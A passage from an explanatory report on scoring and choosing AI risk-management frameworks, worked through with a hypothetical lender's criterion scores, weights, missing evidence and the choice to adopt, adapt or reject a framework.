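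For most organisations, a minimum score combined with an average is easier to explain. The lender could require a repair for any score below 2 before anyone relies on the framework, and use the average to compare the frameworks that pass.

### Why the weights come first

With equal weights, each of the five criteria counts for 20% of the average. Framework A loses to B if the criterion on which A scores 0 counts for more than 25%, because A's scores of 4 on the other criteria then contribute less than 3, which is B's average. Someone who has already seen the scores could therefore make either framework win by moving a few percentage points, and present the choice of weights as professional judgement. To prevent this, Prabhakar and colleagues allow custom weights only if the assessor declares and justifies them before scoring, and they also require the equal-weight result.

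Weights can matter as much as the choice of method. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on invented data for ten countries, one change of weights altered the ranking about as much as a typical change of method did. The two countries with the most uneven scores moved furthest. The researchers suggest reporting the range of ranks each candidate gets under several defensible methods, and using the simplest method if the range is narrow.

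The assessor also needs a rule for missing evidence. If she can't find evidence on framework A's weakest criterion and leaves it out, A's average rises from 3.2 to 4.0. Prabhakar and colleagues mark such items "not scorable" and report what share of the criteria they could score. This is fairer than assuming the worst, but it could reward an organisation for withholding bad news. Before relying on a framework for a high-risk system, the lender should get the missing evidence.

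Several people should score the framework separately before they discuss it. Alaga and colleagues describe a version of this called a Delphi study. Participants see one another's anonymous grades and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their own grades. Alaga and colleagues warn that people may adopt the view of the leading expert instead of the one with the best argument. At the lender, staff might defer to the director, so the record should include everyone's original scores.

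### When the criteria conflict

Wide coverage makes a framework harder to use. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents. A Californian bill contained 10, a framework designed to unify controls contained 42, and NIST's generative AI profile contained 203. At half an hour each, 42 measures would take 21 hours per system, and 203 would take about 100. The longer list doesn't necessarily cover more, since one broad measure can replace several narrow ones. The paper sorts the measures into 23 groups, which a firm with a short list can use to see what it has left out.

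Frequently extending a framework makes its results harder to compare over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had seven indicators for current harms, and the July 2026 edition had nine. Between the two editions, OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The two extra indicators alone could explain a change that small, so the lower grade is poor evidence that the company got worse. Prabhakar and colleagues would keep a stable core for comparison and put new topics in separate modules, which would affect the core score only if the assessor had said in advance that they would.

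Local fit can conflict with common standards even when everyone uses the same words. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" and "risk management" to mean different actions, carried out by different people. Two business units could both report that they had done red teaming even if one hired outside attackers and the other spent an afternoon trying rude prompts. A common standard has to specify the action, which leaves each unit less room to vary it.

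The right compromise depends on the organisation:

| Conflict | Small firm | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage or ease of use | A short list, checked once against the 23 groups | A long list, with screening so that most systems need only part of it | Wide coverage of severe risks, tested by specialists |
| Extension or comparability | Changes whenever the firm needs them | A core that stays fixed for a year, with new modules at any time | Immediate extension when tests reveal a new danger, with results under the old and new rules |
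| Local fit or common standards | A ready-made profile for its sector | Common risk tiers and records, with local test methods | Its own tests, described in terms that outsiders can compare |

A small firm with three AI systems loses little if their assessments can't be compared, because its manager can look at all three systems. A bank loses more, since its head office may have to explain to a supervisor why two branches treated the same kind of system differently. Narrow coverage is hardest to justify for an AI developer, because every company that uses its models may inherit the risks the developer missed.

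### The lender's completed assessment

Suppose the hypothetical lender's framework has a core with modules, and all ten people who took its usability test passed. Nobody has asked applicants about the framework, and a committee that meets quarterly still decides on changes to how officers work. Staff check random applications for errors.

The lender scores each criterion from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful, 1 means a major fault, 2 means usable with a serious gap, 3 means minor gaps, and 4 means nothing worth fixing. The scores describe the framework's design, and a separate column shows which step on the ladder of evidence the lender has reached.

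| Criterion | Score | Evidence | Step reached | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 2 | Screening saves 3,960 hours but missed one of ten high-risk systems | Used | Correct the form and screen the low-tier systems again |
| Extendability | 3 | A new module should take 26 working days | Published | Confirm that the software blocks new powers until their module is ready |
| Representation | 2 | The register covers 9 of 15 relevant kinds of risk | Published | Add the missing six, starting with fraud, and consult debt advisers |
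| Transparency | 3 | Ten of ten people passed the usability test | Known | Publish the list of systems and yearly error figures |
| Long-term orientation | 2 | A rise in wrong refusals could stay hidden for 12.6 months | Used | Check refusals instead, which cuts this to 2.5 months |
| Authority | 1 | A warning can take 70 working days to change anything | Published | Let the director decide between committee meetings |
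| Compliance | 2 | Staff assessed 13 of 20 systems before launch | Changes decisions, for 3 of 20 systems | Block any launch that has no dated assessment |
| Effectiveness | Not scorable | Nobody has compared harm with and without the framework | None | Try one change with half of the loan officers |

On the Munich criteria alone, the framework averages 2.4 and no score is below 2, so it would pass. Adding authority and compliance lowers the average only to 2.1, but the score of 1 for authority is below the minimum, so the framework fails. Letting the director make decisions between meetings requires almost no resources and would remove most of the 70-day delay.

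A manager who looked only at the average might raise extendability and transparency from 3 to 4 each instead of raising authority from 1 to 3. Both changes would increase the average by the same amount, but with the first, warnings would still have to wait for the committee.

Some scores also have stronger evidence behind them than others. The 2 for compliance comes from records with dates, but the 3 for extendability is based on a plan that nobody has carried out. If the lender is about to give its assistant new powers, it should test that plan before relying on the extendability score.

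### When to adopt, adapt or reject

An organisation can adopt a framework as it stands if every score reaches the minimum and a trial shows that staff complete the assessments before they make decisions. The trial must cover a few real systems, at least one of them high-risk. A newly published framework can't rise above the lowest level of evidence without a trial.

Adapting a framework makes sense when the organisation can fix the weak points itself. Framework A could then be the better choice despite its 0. If the 0 is for long-term orientation and the lender adds monitoring that scores a 3, A's average rises to 3.8 and its lowest score equals B's. Until the monitoring works, the lender shouldn't rely on A for its scoring model.

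Rejecting a framework is right when it was written for a different purpose and most of it would need rewriting. A lender that started from a frontier safety framework would have to replace thresholds for biological weapons with rules about loans, so it would save time by starting from a profile for financial firms. The lender can't reject the AI Act this way, because the law applies whichever framework it chooses.

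Replacing the framework won't help if the directors refuse to let anyone restrict a profitable system, because a published framework can call for a person with that authority but only the organisation can appoint one. The hypothetical lender's directors have not refused, so the lender should adapt its current framework by changing the committee rule now, screening the low-tier systems again, and then repeating the scoring with the same weights.
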